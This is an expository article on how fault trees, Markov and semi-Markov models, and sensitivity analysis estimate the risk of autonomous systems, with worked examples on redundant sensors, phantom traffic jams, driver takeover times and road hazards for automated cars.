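# Markov Models, Fault Trees and Sensitivity Analysis for Assessing Emergent Behaviour of Autonomous Systems

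## How the three methods work and what emergent behaviour means

Engineers use fault trees, Markov models and sensitivity analysis to estimate how likely a machine is to fail dangerously and to identify which of its parts most affect that estimate. These methods are familiar in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers now also apply them to autonomous systems, which are machines and software that choose their own actions without a person directing each one, such as driverless cars, robot swarms and software agents built on language models.

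In most of this work, the harm starts with a fault, such as a stuck valve or a part that a technician refitted backwards. Autonomous systems can also cause harm when every part works as its designer intended, because of how machines, people and surroundings interact. Behaviour that arises from these interactions is called emergent behaviour. Whether methods built around faults can deal with it depends on fairly small details of how each method works.

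### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. NASA was slower to adopt it. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early Apollo calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

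To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards, writing down the immediate causes at each step. Gates join causes to effects. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the effect, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst stops at basic events for which data are available, such as the failure of a pump. A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would leave a set that no longer causes the top event.

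Listing the minimal cut sets is often the most useful step, even before any numbers are added. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the example of a computer with one bus, one power supply, two processors, of which it needs one, and three memory units, of which it needs two. The processors are duplicated, but both halves of the machine draw on the same power supply. The supply therefore appears on both sides of the AND gate, and its failure alone is a minimal cut set. So is the failure of the bus. The other minimal cut sets are the failure of both processors and the failure of any two memory units.

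For the probabilities, the standard assumption is that a component fails at a constant rate λ. The chance that it fails within a time t is then P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. If the basic events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results across cut sets. (The sum counts some overlaps twice, which hardly matters while the probabilities stay below about 0.1.)

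For example, a vehicle might have two identical distance sensors and need only one of them to drive safely. Each sensor fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, and the vehicle runs for 10 hours with no chance of repair.

- One given sensor fails: 1 − e^(−0.0001 × 10) ≈ 0.001
- Both fail: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times lower than for a single sensor, but the figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. Identical sensors share a factory, a software version, a mechanic and the weather. When one such shared influence disables several components at about the same time, engineers call it a common-cause failure and add it to the tree as a separate basic event under an OR gate. If its probability is 0.00001, the probability of the top event rises to 0.000011, eleven times the earlier figure, and the common cause accounts for 91 per cent of it.

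The figure of 0.00001 rests on a mild assumption, that one sensor failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other sensor. Adding a third identical sensor barely helps, because the probability that all three fail independently drops to one in a billion but the total stays at about 0.00001. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with the same figures, in which failure from a common cause is 10,000 times as likely as independent failure. They also advise distrusting any top-event probability of one in a billion or lower. They call such numbers "fictitious", and such numbers generally mean that the analyst has not found the likelier causes.

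Some of the handbook's other rules are more relevant to autonomous systems. A fault tree is not exhaustive, since it contains only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. Where two systems send signals to each other, as a controller and an engine do, the analyst has to cut the loop, because otherwise the tree would show the controller's failure as a cause of itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues also recommend leaving out conditions outside the design limits, unless there is a special reason to include them, and human "errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because the list of such errors would be endless. These rules are sensible for a rocket engine, but they exclude many of the conditions in which interactions occur.

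### Markov models

A basic fault tree does not model time. An AND gate requires two failures but does not distinguish which came first. *Model-based Dependability Analysis*, by Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues, lists this among the main limitations of the classical method. A Markov model does include time. The analyst lists the states the system can be in and gives a rate for each possible move between them.

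The sensor pair needs three states: no sensor failed, one failed, both failed. From the starting state either sensor can go, so the rate of leaving is 2λ; once one has gone, the other follows at rate λ. Write the probabilities of the three states at time t as a row p = (p₀, p₁, p₂). They change according to

dp/dt = pQ

where Q is the table of rates:

| From \ To | None failed | One failed | Both failed |
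|---|---|---|---|
| None failed | −2λ | 2λ | 0 |
| One failed | 0 | −λ | λ |
| Both failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each off-diagonal entry is the rate of moving from one state to another, and each diagonal entry makes its row add up to zero. If nothing has failed at the start, the solution is p₂ = (1 − e^(−λt))², which gives one in a million, as in the fault tree.

The extra work is worthwhile once repair is included. If a failed sensor can restart itself in an hour on average, the table gains a rate of 1 per hour from "one failed" back to "none failed". The probability of losing both sensors at some point in the 10 hours then falls to about 0.00000018, less than a fifth of what it was. Adding the common cause, as a direct jump from "none failed" to "both failed" at 0.000001 per hour, brings the total to about 0.0000102, compared with 0.000011 without any repair. The restart function therefore removes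 over 80 per cent of the independent double failures but reduces the overall probability by less than a tenth.

A Markov model can also keep track of order. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a primary unit, a standby spare, and a switch that brings the spare in. If the switch fails after the primary unit has gone, the spare is already running and nothing happens. If the switch fails first, the later loss of the primary unit brings the system down. The same two failures occur in both stories, and a Markov model simply gives the two sequences separate states. (Dynamic fault trees, which have extra gates for order and timing, handle such cases too; software typically solves them by converting them into Markov models.)

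All this depends on two assumptions. One is memorylessness, which means that the rates depend only on the present state. A sensor that has run for 5,000 hours then has the same chance of failing in the next hour as a new one. This is reasonable for the middle of a component's life, when the failure rate is roughly constant because early defects have already shown up and wear has not yet set in. It is less plausible for repairs, since it implies that a restart already three hours under way is no nearer completion than one that has just begun. Semi-Markov models relax this assumption by letting the time spent in a state follow any distribution.

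The other assumption is that the list of states is complete. This is easy to violate without noticing. Every row of Q adds up to zero, so probability can only move among the listed states, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ will add up to exactly 1 even if the analyst has forgotten a state.

A system of n components that each either work or do not has 2ⁿ joint states, which is 1,024 for ten components, about a million for twenty and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. This growth is known as state explosion. The sensor pair needed only three states instead of four because the sensors are interchangeable and only the number of failures matters. The same simplification reduces a system of three processors, two memories and a bus from 64 joint states to 24, but it is not enough for systems whose components move around. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have 10²⁰ joint positions if robots can share a cell. Treating the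 robots as interchangeable still leaves more than 40 trillion, not counting the direction each robot faces.

### Sensitivity analysis

A fault tree or a Markov model turns inputs into an output. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output moves when the inputs do. With q₁ and q₂ for the failure probabilities of the two sensors and c for the common cause, the tree for the sensor pair comes down to

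P ≈ q₁q₂ + c

and the simplest measure is the partial derivative, the rate at which P changes with one input while the others stay fixed. For the first sensor it is q₂, or 0.001. For the common cause it is almost exactly 1. Lowering c by some small amount therefore does a thousand times as much good as lowering q₁ by the same amount.

Reliability engineers have a version of this called Birnbaum importance. They compute the top-event probability as if a basic event were certain, compute it again as if the event were impossible, and subtract. For a sensor that gives 0.00101 − 0.00001 = 0.001. (With independent basic events, Birnbaum importance and the partial derivative always agree.)

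| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Share of top-event probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 fails on its own | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9% |
| Sensor 2 fails on its own | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9% |
| Common cause | 0.00001 | 0.999999 | 91% |

The two sensors have the same 9 per cent because they belong to the same cut set. The last column is needed because Birnbaum importance ignores how likely an event is, so a meteorite that destroyed both sensors would also score close to 1. In practice, a few events tend to dominate rankings like this. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the top-event probability.

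Derivatives are local, meaning they describe only what happens near one set of input values. The usual next step is to change one input at a time by a larger amount. Doubling c raises P from 0.000011 to 0.000021, while doubling the failure rate λ of both sensors raises it only to 0.000014. Global methods vary all the inputs together over their whole plausible ranges, generally by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws 10,000 or more random sets of input values and calculates P for each, and the analyst then works out how much of the spread in P comes from each input.

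How λ is drawn matters because both sensors have the same λ. If the true rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both. Suppose λ follows a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. Drawing one value for both sensors then gives an average probability of independent double failure about seven times as high as drawing a separate value for each.

The analyses so far vary the numbers inside a given formula, so they address only uncertainty about parameters. Whether c belongs in the formula is uncertainty about the structure of the model. An analyst who has written P = q₁q₂ can take every derivative and run a million Monte Carlo draws without finding the common cause. A wide enough range for λ would happen to include the right answer, since a failure rate a little over three times as high also gives 0.000011. But that analyst would buy better sensors of the same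 make, when the remedy is a second sensor of a different make. To test the structure, someone has to think of an alternative model, build it and compare the two.

### What counts as emergent

Emergence has no agreed definition. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) trace part of the confusion to the number of fields that use the word, from philosophy of science to control engineering. The definitions share the idea of a property of the whole that comes from interactions among the parts. For assessing machines, it is enough to define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from these interactions and that nobody could infer by examining each part separately.

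The philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence more precisely and narrowly in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He starts with a system made of parts, a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, the starting conditions and any outside influences. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from these, but only by simulation, because there is no shortcut to running the rule step by step.

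Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino spreads outward and sheds smaller patterns. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and it stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with human limitations, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate it. He finds strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for, "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no science that needs it.

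Where Bedau sorts by what it takes to derive a property, Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, sorts by feedback:

| Type | Feedback | Examples | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Nominal | None from the whole back to the parts | The working of a watch, the pressure of a gas, an avalanche | Predictable |
| II. Weak | From the group back to its members, either damping or amplifying | Flocks of birds, foraging ants; fads and market bubbles | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
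| III. Multiple | Many loops, damping and amplifying at once | Stock markets, leopard spots, ecosystems | Chaotic or not predictable |
| IV. Strong | All of the above, and between different evolving systems | New levels of organisation that do not reduce to their elements | Not predictable even in principle |

Types I, II and IV correspond to what other writers call nominal, weak and strong emergence, and type III is Fromm's addition. The match is inexact, because Fromm places the patterns of the Game of Life in type III, although they are Bedau's model case of weak emergence. The feedback column is the useful part for safety analysis. Fault trees work well for a watch, where each part has one fixed role and nothing flows back from the whole. They become harder to apply from type II onward, because the analyst has to cut the feedback in order to draw the tree.

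Emergent behaviour is easy to confuse with component failure and dynamic behaviour. In a component failure, an identifiable part has stopped doing its job. Dynamic behaviour depends on order and timing, and it can overlap with emergence, but a system can be dynamic without being emergent. The standby switch is an example, because the order of two failures matters, but testing the three parts separately would provide all the numbers needed for the analysis.

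Whether emergence requires surprise is disputed. Many writers tie emergence to the observer's surprise, and Vega and Nowzari conclude that the concept is ultimately subjective, depending on what the observer perceives and already knows. They also point out that if surprise defines emergence, a system's classification may change as people come to understand it better. That makes surprise a poor basis for safety work, because understanding a hazard does not remove it and engineers need a stable category. Bedau's approach is the better guide here. Surprise is not sufficient for emergence either, since a sensor failure from an unlisted cause is very surprising but is a component fault, not emergent behaviour.

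### A traffic jam as a test case

Traffic jams can form without an accident or roadworks, and traffic researchers call these phantom jams. In an experiment published in 2008, researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres per hour. The track had no bottleneck, but small fluctuations in speed grew as each driver reacted to the car in front, until a cluster of stopped cars formed and the jam moved backwards around the track.

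Automation does not necessarily prevent this. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set gap behind the one ahead. The property that matters is string stability, which *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) defines as small disturbances dying out as they pass from one vehicle to the next. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) reports tests of seven car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. All seven were unstable at both the shortest and the longest following settings. In a line of eight identical cars, a disturbance grew from 6 to 25 miles per hour, or roughly 20 per cent per car. At that point the last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which returned control to the driver.

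Later evidence is more mixed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several such experiments. In one, traffic became noticeably smoother when a single car switched on its controller with a long gap. Others, including a test of five cars from four manufacturers, found instability. The paper also highlights how strongly the result depends on the gap setting, which drivers choose.

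The jam passes the test for emergence. No component failed, and each controller kept following the car in front. Timing matters, but there is no sequence of failures to write down. The jam would not surprise traffic engineers, who have models for predicting it. It fits Bedau's strict definition less well. The 2019 tests judged stability from equations fitted to one car following another, so engineers can calculate whether disturbances grow without simulating the whole motorway, even if they cannot calculate where and when a particular jam will form. The plainer definition still counts the jam as emergent, which seems right because driving one car down an empty road would reveal nothing about it.

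In Ruijters and Stoelinga's formal definition, a fault tree takes a set of failed basic events and returns whether the top event occurs. AND, OR and "two out of three" gates all need at least one input to occur, so the top event cannot occur when the set is empty. The notation therefore cannot represent a traffic jam in which nothing has gone wrong. To get around this, handbooks permit the analyst to add a basic event such as "traffic density above the critical value". But the analyst must already know that a critical density exists, and the tree then adds little to that knowledge.

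Markov models are less restrictive, because their states can describe things other than failures, such as speeds and gaps. However, sorting the speed of each of the 22 cars into just ten bands gives 10²² joint states, which is too many to model. A much smaller model could track only the number of cars in the jam, but someone would then have to supply the rates at which cars join and leave it, and those rates are what needed explaining.

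Sensitivity analysis works well here if there is already a model of how cars follow one another. Suppose each car passes on a braking disturbance multiplied by a factor g. With g = 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the disturbance remains after 100 cars. With g = 1.05, the formula gives 130 times the original, so real traffic would stop long before that point. A derivative taken on a single car at g = 0.95 is small and does not reveal this change in behaviour. A global search across gap settings would find the threshold at g = 1.

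### What an assessor has at design time

Design time is the period before a system goes into service, when changes are still cheap. Sharvia and colleagues give this as the reason to start assessing early. They add that engineers usually build fault trees by hand from an informal description of the system, which may go out of date quickly as the design moves on. Newer tools generate the trees from the design model itself, or inject faults into an executable version of the design and check whether a safety requirement still holds. The checking tools can find violations under normal conditions as well as faulty ones, and that makes them more promising for emergent harm than a tree is. (Probabilistic model checking goes further and computes how likely a violation is.)

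Data on component failures are limited but usable. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources of failure rates, from records of the actual component in actual missions down to standard reliability handbooks. A new design will often have only the lower-ranked sources, but generic figures can still give a range for the answer. The importance of different events often varies by orders of magnitude, so a rough failure rate is frequently enough to rank them.

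No such handbook exists for interactions. Nobody publishes a standard rate at which following cars amplify a tap on the brakes, and the rate would depend on other companies' controllers, traffic density and the gaps people choose. The designer has the new machine's control law and can simulate a hundred copies following one another before building any, but doesn't know how everything else on the road will behave and has no record of near misses. There may also be no list of dangerous group behaviours, and an analyst cannot begin a fault tree without one to use as the top event.

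## Automated cars: failing sensors, human takeover and road hazards

Most safety models for automated cars deal with failures in a single car, although a traffic jam can involve hundreds of cars that are all working properly. The simplest models cover only sensor failures.

### Eight sensors and 256 states

*Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis* (Häring, Mopuru and colleagues, 2023) models a car with two cameras, two radars, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and two GPS receivers. Each sensor either works or has failed, so the model has 2⁸ = 256 states. In each transition, one sensor fails or starts working again.

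Listing the states is mechanical, but choosing a fixed rule for which ones are critical takes judgement. Here the whole system counts as failed once both sensors of one kind have failed, and no repair can bring it back. These failed states are called absorbing because the system can enter them but never leave. A car that has lost one sensor of each kind, four in all, is therefore still driving, while a car that has lost only its two cameras is not. The rule leaves 81 states in which the car drives and 108 absorbing states in which exactly one pair has failed. The other 67, including the state in which all eight sensors have failed, never occur because the car has already stopped.

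The group used constant sample rates based on its own earlier work, with the same repair rate for every sensor. It set the failure rates of the first camera and the first lidar very high, to represent something like dirt on the front of the car. Most of the probability then ended up in the nearest absorbing states, where the second camera or the second lidar had also failed.

A second camera adds little reliability if it fails often. Suppose a repair takes an hour on average and a clean camera fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. Two clean cameras will both be out at the same time about once in 50 million hours. If dirt makes one of them fail once an hour, both will be out about once in 13,000 hours, which is hardly better than having one clean camera.

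Häring and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should add sensors that are insensitive to the critical cause, such as rain or snow. But under their labelling rule, losing both cameras ends the trip even if the lidars still work, so the model cannot represent one kind of sensor compensating for another.

The model also leaves out the driver, the surroundings and other road users. Adding them takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary laptop needs about an hour for 10,000 states, and the group's most detailed breakdown of a car, into 26 parts, has at least 67 million. *Dynamically resolving and abstracting Markov models for system resilience analysis*, a companion paper by Häring, Sandela and colleagues (2023), includes a driver, a pedestrian, the weather, the lighting, the traffic density and the street layout, along with four technical functions. However, each part has two states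 and changes state at its own constant rate, whatever the other parts are doing, so the model includes no interaction between the car and other road users. For example, the pedestrian is as likely to become a problem in front of a braking car as in front of a speeding one.

### Fault trees that keep track of order

Nobody would want to write down the states of a complete driving computer by hand. One alternative is to draw a dynamic fault tree and let software convert it into a Markov model. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, a collaboration between BMW and RWTH Aachen University, did this for the part of a car that perceives the road, plans a path and steers along it. Besides AND and OR, their trees use these elements:

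- A priority-AND gate occurs only if its inputs occur in order from left to right.
- A spare gate covers parts that take over from one another. Each part switches on when the one before it fails. A part in cold standby cannot fail while it waits, and a part in warm standby fails at a reduced rate.
- A functional dependency forces some events to occur when a trigger occurs. If a data bus fails, for example, every computer behind it receives faulty input.
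- A sequence enforcer rules out every order of failures except one.

The standby switch from the previous section shows how the conversion works. Here it connects a main computer to a fallback computer in cold standby, so only the main computer or the switch can fail first.

1. The main computer fails. The car drives on in a degraded state, and the system fails if the fallback fails too.
2. The switch fails. Nobody notices until the main computer fails, and then the system fails as well. This is the priority-AND gate at work.

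The model therefore has four states: all working, degraded, switch silently broken, and failed. If each of the three parts fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the probability of system failure within 10 hours is about one in a million, half of it through the degraded state and half through the silently broken switch. An ordinary fault tree gives two in a million because it ignores the order of failures and the fact that one part is on standby. Software can build the same kind of model from large fault trees. It fails one basic event at a time, records the order where it matters, merges states that behave identically, and labels each state as working, degraded or failed.

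Ghadhab and colleagues compared three safety concepts. In one, three identical paths do the whole job and a voter discards any single path that disagrees. In another, a full-featured path drives while a simpler safety path checks it and can take over. In the third, a main path detects its own faults and hands over to a fallback in cold standby. They placed these on different arrangements of computers, giving eight variants, six of which are shown here:

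| Variant | Basic events | Markov states | Fails within 10,000 hours | Mean time to failure (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three paths and a voter | 76 | 5,377 | 1.6% | 86,000 |
| Safety path running on two cores | 70 | 5,953 | 1.0% | 340,000 |
| Safety path on one core, with encoded software that exposes hardware errors | 57 | 1,153 | 1.2% | 110,000 |
| Main path with cold fallback | 57 | 385 | 1.0% | 310,000 |
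| Full and safety paths on one shared computer | 58 | 193 | 6.0% | 69,000 |
| Safety path, eight computers, two buses, more sensors and actuators | 114 | 5,179,105 | 1.7% | 270,000 |

Because of the common-cause problem, putting both paths on one computer makes failure six times as likely as in the best variants. Comparisons also depend on the measure used. The two safety-path designs with a single bus are similarly reliable over 10,000 hours, but one lasts three times as long as the other on average. The largest model has over five million states, but the software could estimate its reliability to within 1 per cent in 12 seconds by building only about 206,000 of them.

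The group also calculated how often the system fails without first passing through a degraded state. In the variant with the safety path on two cores, such failures account for nearly all of the 1.0 per cent, so requiring the car to stop within an hour of losing a path would hardly change the total. Part of the reason is that the car needs all four of its actuators, the devices that steer, brake and accelerate, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over 10,000 hours, actuator failures alone contribute 0.4 per cent, whichever safety concept the designer picks.

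All the variants fail at an average rate of at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸ that Ghadhab and colleagues give for the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars. This result can't be used to judge real cars, because they chose the model's input rates for presentation. Their assumption that the functions themselves contain no systematic faults is more important, because it means that the perception software in the model is always correct when its hardware works.

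With functional dependencies, the analyst no longer has to cut a loop in which two blocks feed each other, as an ordinary fault tree requires. But only failures propagate around the loop, so the tree still can't represent two blocks that both work correctly but whose effects on each other cause a problem.

Zeller and Montrone (2021) of Siemens, in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains to Analyze Complex, Software-Controlled Systems*, limit the number of states in another way. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree with inputs and outputs. They replace these trees with small Markov models only where the order of events matters. Two components with ten states each then need 20 states instead of 100. Their example is a radio-controlled car with an emergency brake and two ultrasonic sensors, one of them a cold spare. In a billion hours, the brake fails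 to act about 21 times and activates for no reason about 1,000 times.

In this method, an event that affects several components can be included in one of the small Markov models only if its whole effect on the top event passes through that model. Otherwise the calculation cannot be done. This limit is awkward because shared causes are often the most important. The analysis also stops at needless braking and does not cover the danger it creates for the driver behind.

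### When healthy computers disagree

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov models to compare four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without a human standing by. The comparison includes a way for the car to get into danger with no failed parts. One design has three channels and a vote. The other three divide the work among a part that drives, a part that checks and a part that takes over. Of these, the "channel-wise" design stops the car after any single failure, while the "layer-wise" design, which has two layers with their own checkers, can keep going after some failures. The third, AD-EYE, has a supervisor that sets limits on the main channel, but nothing checks its fallback.

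All four have the same constant failure rates, 10⁻⁵ per hour for complex parts and 10⁻⁶ for simple ones. In the baseline, 12.5 per cent of failures in complex parts have a common cause, and 30 per cent of failed complex parts send wrong commands instead of going silent. When the system cannot decide what to do, it carries out a stored emergency stop, which works 85 per cent of the time.

Which design is safest depends on how long the car runs. The layer-wise design is safest over the 35,000 hours examined, but with no time limit, AD-EYE is the most likely to end in a safe stop. Designs that keep driving after a first failure stay useful for longer, but this also leaves more time for a second failure to occur. Mean time to failure can be misleading here. In AD-EYE it rises when more failures take the form of wrong commands, partly because the car does not detect that its fallback is faulty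 and keeps driving.

The voting design can also order an emergency stop when nothing has failed. Its three channels run different software so that one bug cannot disable them all, but this means that three healthy channels can propose three different safe paths. The voter then finds no majority and orders the stop. Drago and colleagues tried disagreement rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. At the highest rate, the voting design is the least safe of all. About 39 per cent of cars would have such a disagreement within 5,000 hours, and since 15 per cent of emergency stops go wrong, about 6 per cent of cars would end up in an unsafe state from this cause alone.

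This hazard is a small case of emergent behaviour, because each of the three channels would drive well if tested separately. The Markov model can represent the hazard, but Drago and colleagues supply the disagreement rate as an input rather than deriving it from how the channels plan their paths. They have not checked any of the results against a real car.

### A driver with ten seconds

At Level 3 automation, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the system issues a takeover request. The 2025 review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* uses the ISO definition of takeover time, the interval from the start of the request to the start of manual driving.

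A constant rate is memoryless, so it describes the driver's takeover badly. It makes takeover as likely in the first tenth of a second as in any later tenth, provided the driver has not already taken over, but nobody can look up, understand the road and grip the wheel in a tenth of a second. A constant rate also describes the time allowed badly, because a ten-second countdown always lasts ten seconds.

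Suppose that drivers need 3 seconds on average and that the car allows 10. The chance that the driver is too late then depends almost entirely on the shape of the distributions:

| Driver's time (mean 3 seconds) | Time allowed (mean 10 seconds) | Driver too late |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Constant rate | 23% |
| Constant rate | Exactly 10 seconds | 3.6% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1 second | Exactly 10 seconds | 0.005% |
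| Gamma, standard deviation 1 second | Exactly 10 seconds | 0.0002% |

The top row shows the result from an ordinary Markov model. This result is too high by a factor of more than 4,000 if the lognormal row is correct, and by a factor of more than 100,000 if the gamma row is correct.

Nyberg used a semi-Markov model to examine whether a Level 3 car can be made safe enough. (Work on such models has continued at KTH, a Swedish university, where Nyberg's co-author Kaalen completed a doctoral thesis on quantitative safety analysis in 2026.) One way to picture a semi-Markov model is to give every possible transition its own timer. When the car enters the state "takeover requested", one timer draws the driver's reaction time from a realistic distribution and another counts down the time allowed. Whichever reaches zero first decides the next state. If F(t) is the probability that the driver has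 taken over by time t, and g(t) is the probability density of the time allowed, then

P(too late) = ∫ g(t) [1 − F(t)] dt

taken over all times from zero upwards. With exactly ten seconds allowed, this is just 1 − F(10).

In a semi-Markov model, the timers restart whenever the state changes, which is unrealistic when several processes run at once. For example, if a lorry is closing in from behind and the driver touches the wheel, the change of state restarts the timer for the lorry's approach. Generalised semi-Markov models let such timers keep running, but they are much harder to solve. *Modelling Safety of Autonomous Driving with Semi-Markov Processes*, a student thesis, therefore simulated them directly, using an example from the truck maker Scania.

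The difference between the bottom two rows of the table is harder to deal with. They have the same mean and spread, yet one probability is more than twenty times the other, because the result depends heavily on a few very slow drivers. There is little data on such drivers. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 519 average takeover times from earlier experiments, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It excludes the longest as an outlier, and the rest are at most 8.7 seconds. That exclusion is reasonable for predicting a typical takeover, but the excluded value may be the most interesting one for a safety estimate. Each figure is also an average over several people, which hides the slowest individuals.

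*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time varies strongly with conditions and is not enough to determine whether a takeover is safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation also matter. A model that only checks whether the driver takes over in time would count it as a success if the driver grabbed the wheel within two seconds but swerved into the next lane.

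### Exposure depends on the car

Nyberg also objects to ISO 26262 itself. To decide how strict the requirements for a function should be, engineers following the standard rate how badly someone could get hurt if it fails, how well the driver could control the situation, and how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. The standard treats this last factor, called exposure, as given. This works for a conventional brake, which doesn't affect how often its driver tailgates in the rain. But an automated car chooses its speed, lane and distance from the car in front, so it partly determines which dangers it meets.

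For example, a hypothetical car encounters hard braking ahead 10 times in 1,000 hours and mishandles one case in 10,000. An update halves the share it mishandles but also makes it follow more closely, so it encounters hard braking three times as often. Its accident rate rises by half, but an engineer who took exposure from a table would miss the extra encounters and record an improvement.

Johansson and Sanfridson make a similar argument about the 2018 edition of the standard and add that there may be too many relevant driving situations to list. They propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm and requiring the car to stay below it, however its behaviour distributes the risk. This avoids the false confidence that a fixed exposure figure can give, but someone still has to show that the car meets the limits. A Markov or semi-Markov model can help because its inputs include the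 rate at which the car moves from normal driving into a dangerous situation, and the analyst can make that rate depend on how the car drives.

### Road hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines road hazards and failures of the car in one Markov model. The researchers work at City St George's, University of London, and at Intel in Germany. The model has eight main states, defined by whether the car is in an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In each state that requires braking, the car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it for a while, and the hazard may pass or end in an accident. An accident counts as serious if the car is going faster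 than 15 metres per second and as minor otherwise.

The transition rates between the main states come from recordings of real traffic on multi-lane roads with complex intersections. For example, the data contain 2,870 changes from fast, free driving to braking at speed, with an estimated rate of 171 per hour. The group could not measure how often a hazard turns into an accident, so it tried a range of values.

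| What can fail | Assumed value | Serious accident within 9,100 hours | Minor accident within 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks a hazard | 1 in 1,000 hazards | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks a hazard | 1 in 10,000 hazards | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |
| Driving policy mishandles a hazard seen in time | 10⁻⁵ per hour of hazard | 1.2% | just over 2% |

The driving policy is the software that decides how the car responds to what it sees. In their last experiments, Popov and colleagues varied the failure rates of perception and the driving policy together. Only the policy's reliability in handling hazards seen in time made a visible difference. They take this as a sign that the policy plays the dominant role, and also as an example of defence in depth, since an overlooked hazard caused harm only if the policy then failed too.

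That conclusion depends heavily on the values they chose, as they partly acknowledge. If q is the chance of overlooking a hazard, the accident rate during hazards is roughly

(1 − q) × (rate when seen in time) + q × (rate when seen late)

With the values least favourable to perception, q is 10⁻⁴ and the two rates are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour, so late detection contributes about 1 per cent of the total. But because a hazard lasts only a few seconds, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour means that a hazard seen late leads to a crash about once in a million times. That seems very optimistic for a car that has failed to notice in time that the vehicle in front is braking. If the figure were one in 10,000, perception would matter as much as the driving policy.

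An earlier set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In these, a crash could also happen before the car noticed the hazard. Making the driving policy ten times as reliable reduced serious accidents only from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent, so most of the remaining accidents must have come from hazards the car had not noticed.

The rates between the main states also need care. The recordings contain 3,111 departures from fast driving in an intersection without a hazard, and only two of them led to braking at speed within the intersection. This transition still has the highest rate of the seven, 1,800 per hour, because both stays before braking happened to be short. If the model treats the seven as competing rates, it will take this transition in about a quarter of departures, while the recordings show it in fewer than one in 1,500. Popov and colleagues say that they initially ignored how unevenly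 the transitions occur and built the model from the rates alone. Their finding that perception failures at speed matter more on open road than in intersections may still hold after a correction, but it is worth checking.

They also say that the results compare unfavourably with human drivers, who cover hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths and several million between injuries. At their assumed 60 kilometres per hour, 1.2 per cent in 9,100 hours is one serious accident in about 45 million kilometres. That is more frequent than deaths with human drivers but less frequent than injuries. The model can't be used to decide which comparison is right, because it defines a serious accident only by the car's speed.

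Nyberg's objection also applies here. Popov and colleagues define a road hazard as external to the car and estimate its frequency from human-driven vehicles. An automated car that brakes earlier or leaves a different gap would meet hazards at other rates. They recognise that a car's mistakes can create hazards and that traffic will change as automated cars become common. They suggest updating the rates as new data come in, which works once the cars are on the road. In a set of slides, Popov (2026) lists imperfect simulators among the unsolved problems in assessing such cars.

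### Several cars reacting to one another

For failures inside one car, these models' comparisons between designs are more reliable than their absolute numbers. Every design gets the same assumed rates, so a finding such as the sixfold penalty for a shared computer can hold even if the rates are inexact, provided they are roughly in proportion. Changing one assumption can still affect the comparison, as Ghadhab and colleagues found when better fault detection helped some designs much more than others.

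With several cars, one car's response becomes a hazard for the next. In the road-hazard model, a car in fast, free driving has to brake at speed 171 times per hour on average, regardless of what other cars do. But in a line of cars, the second car should almost certainly have to brake when the first one does. A model that gave each car its own constant rate would therefore give the wrong answer, even with enough computing power to handle the roughly one billion joint states of ten cars with eight states each.

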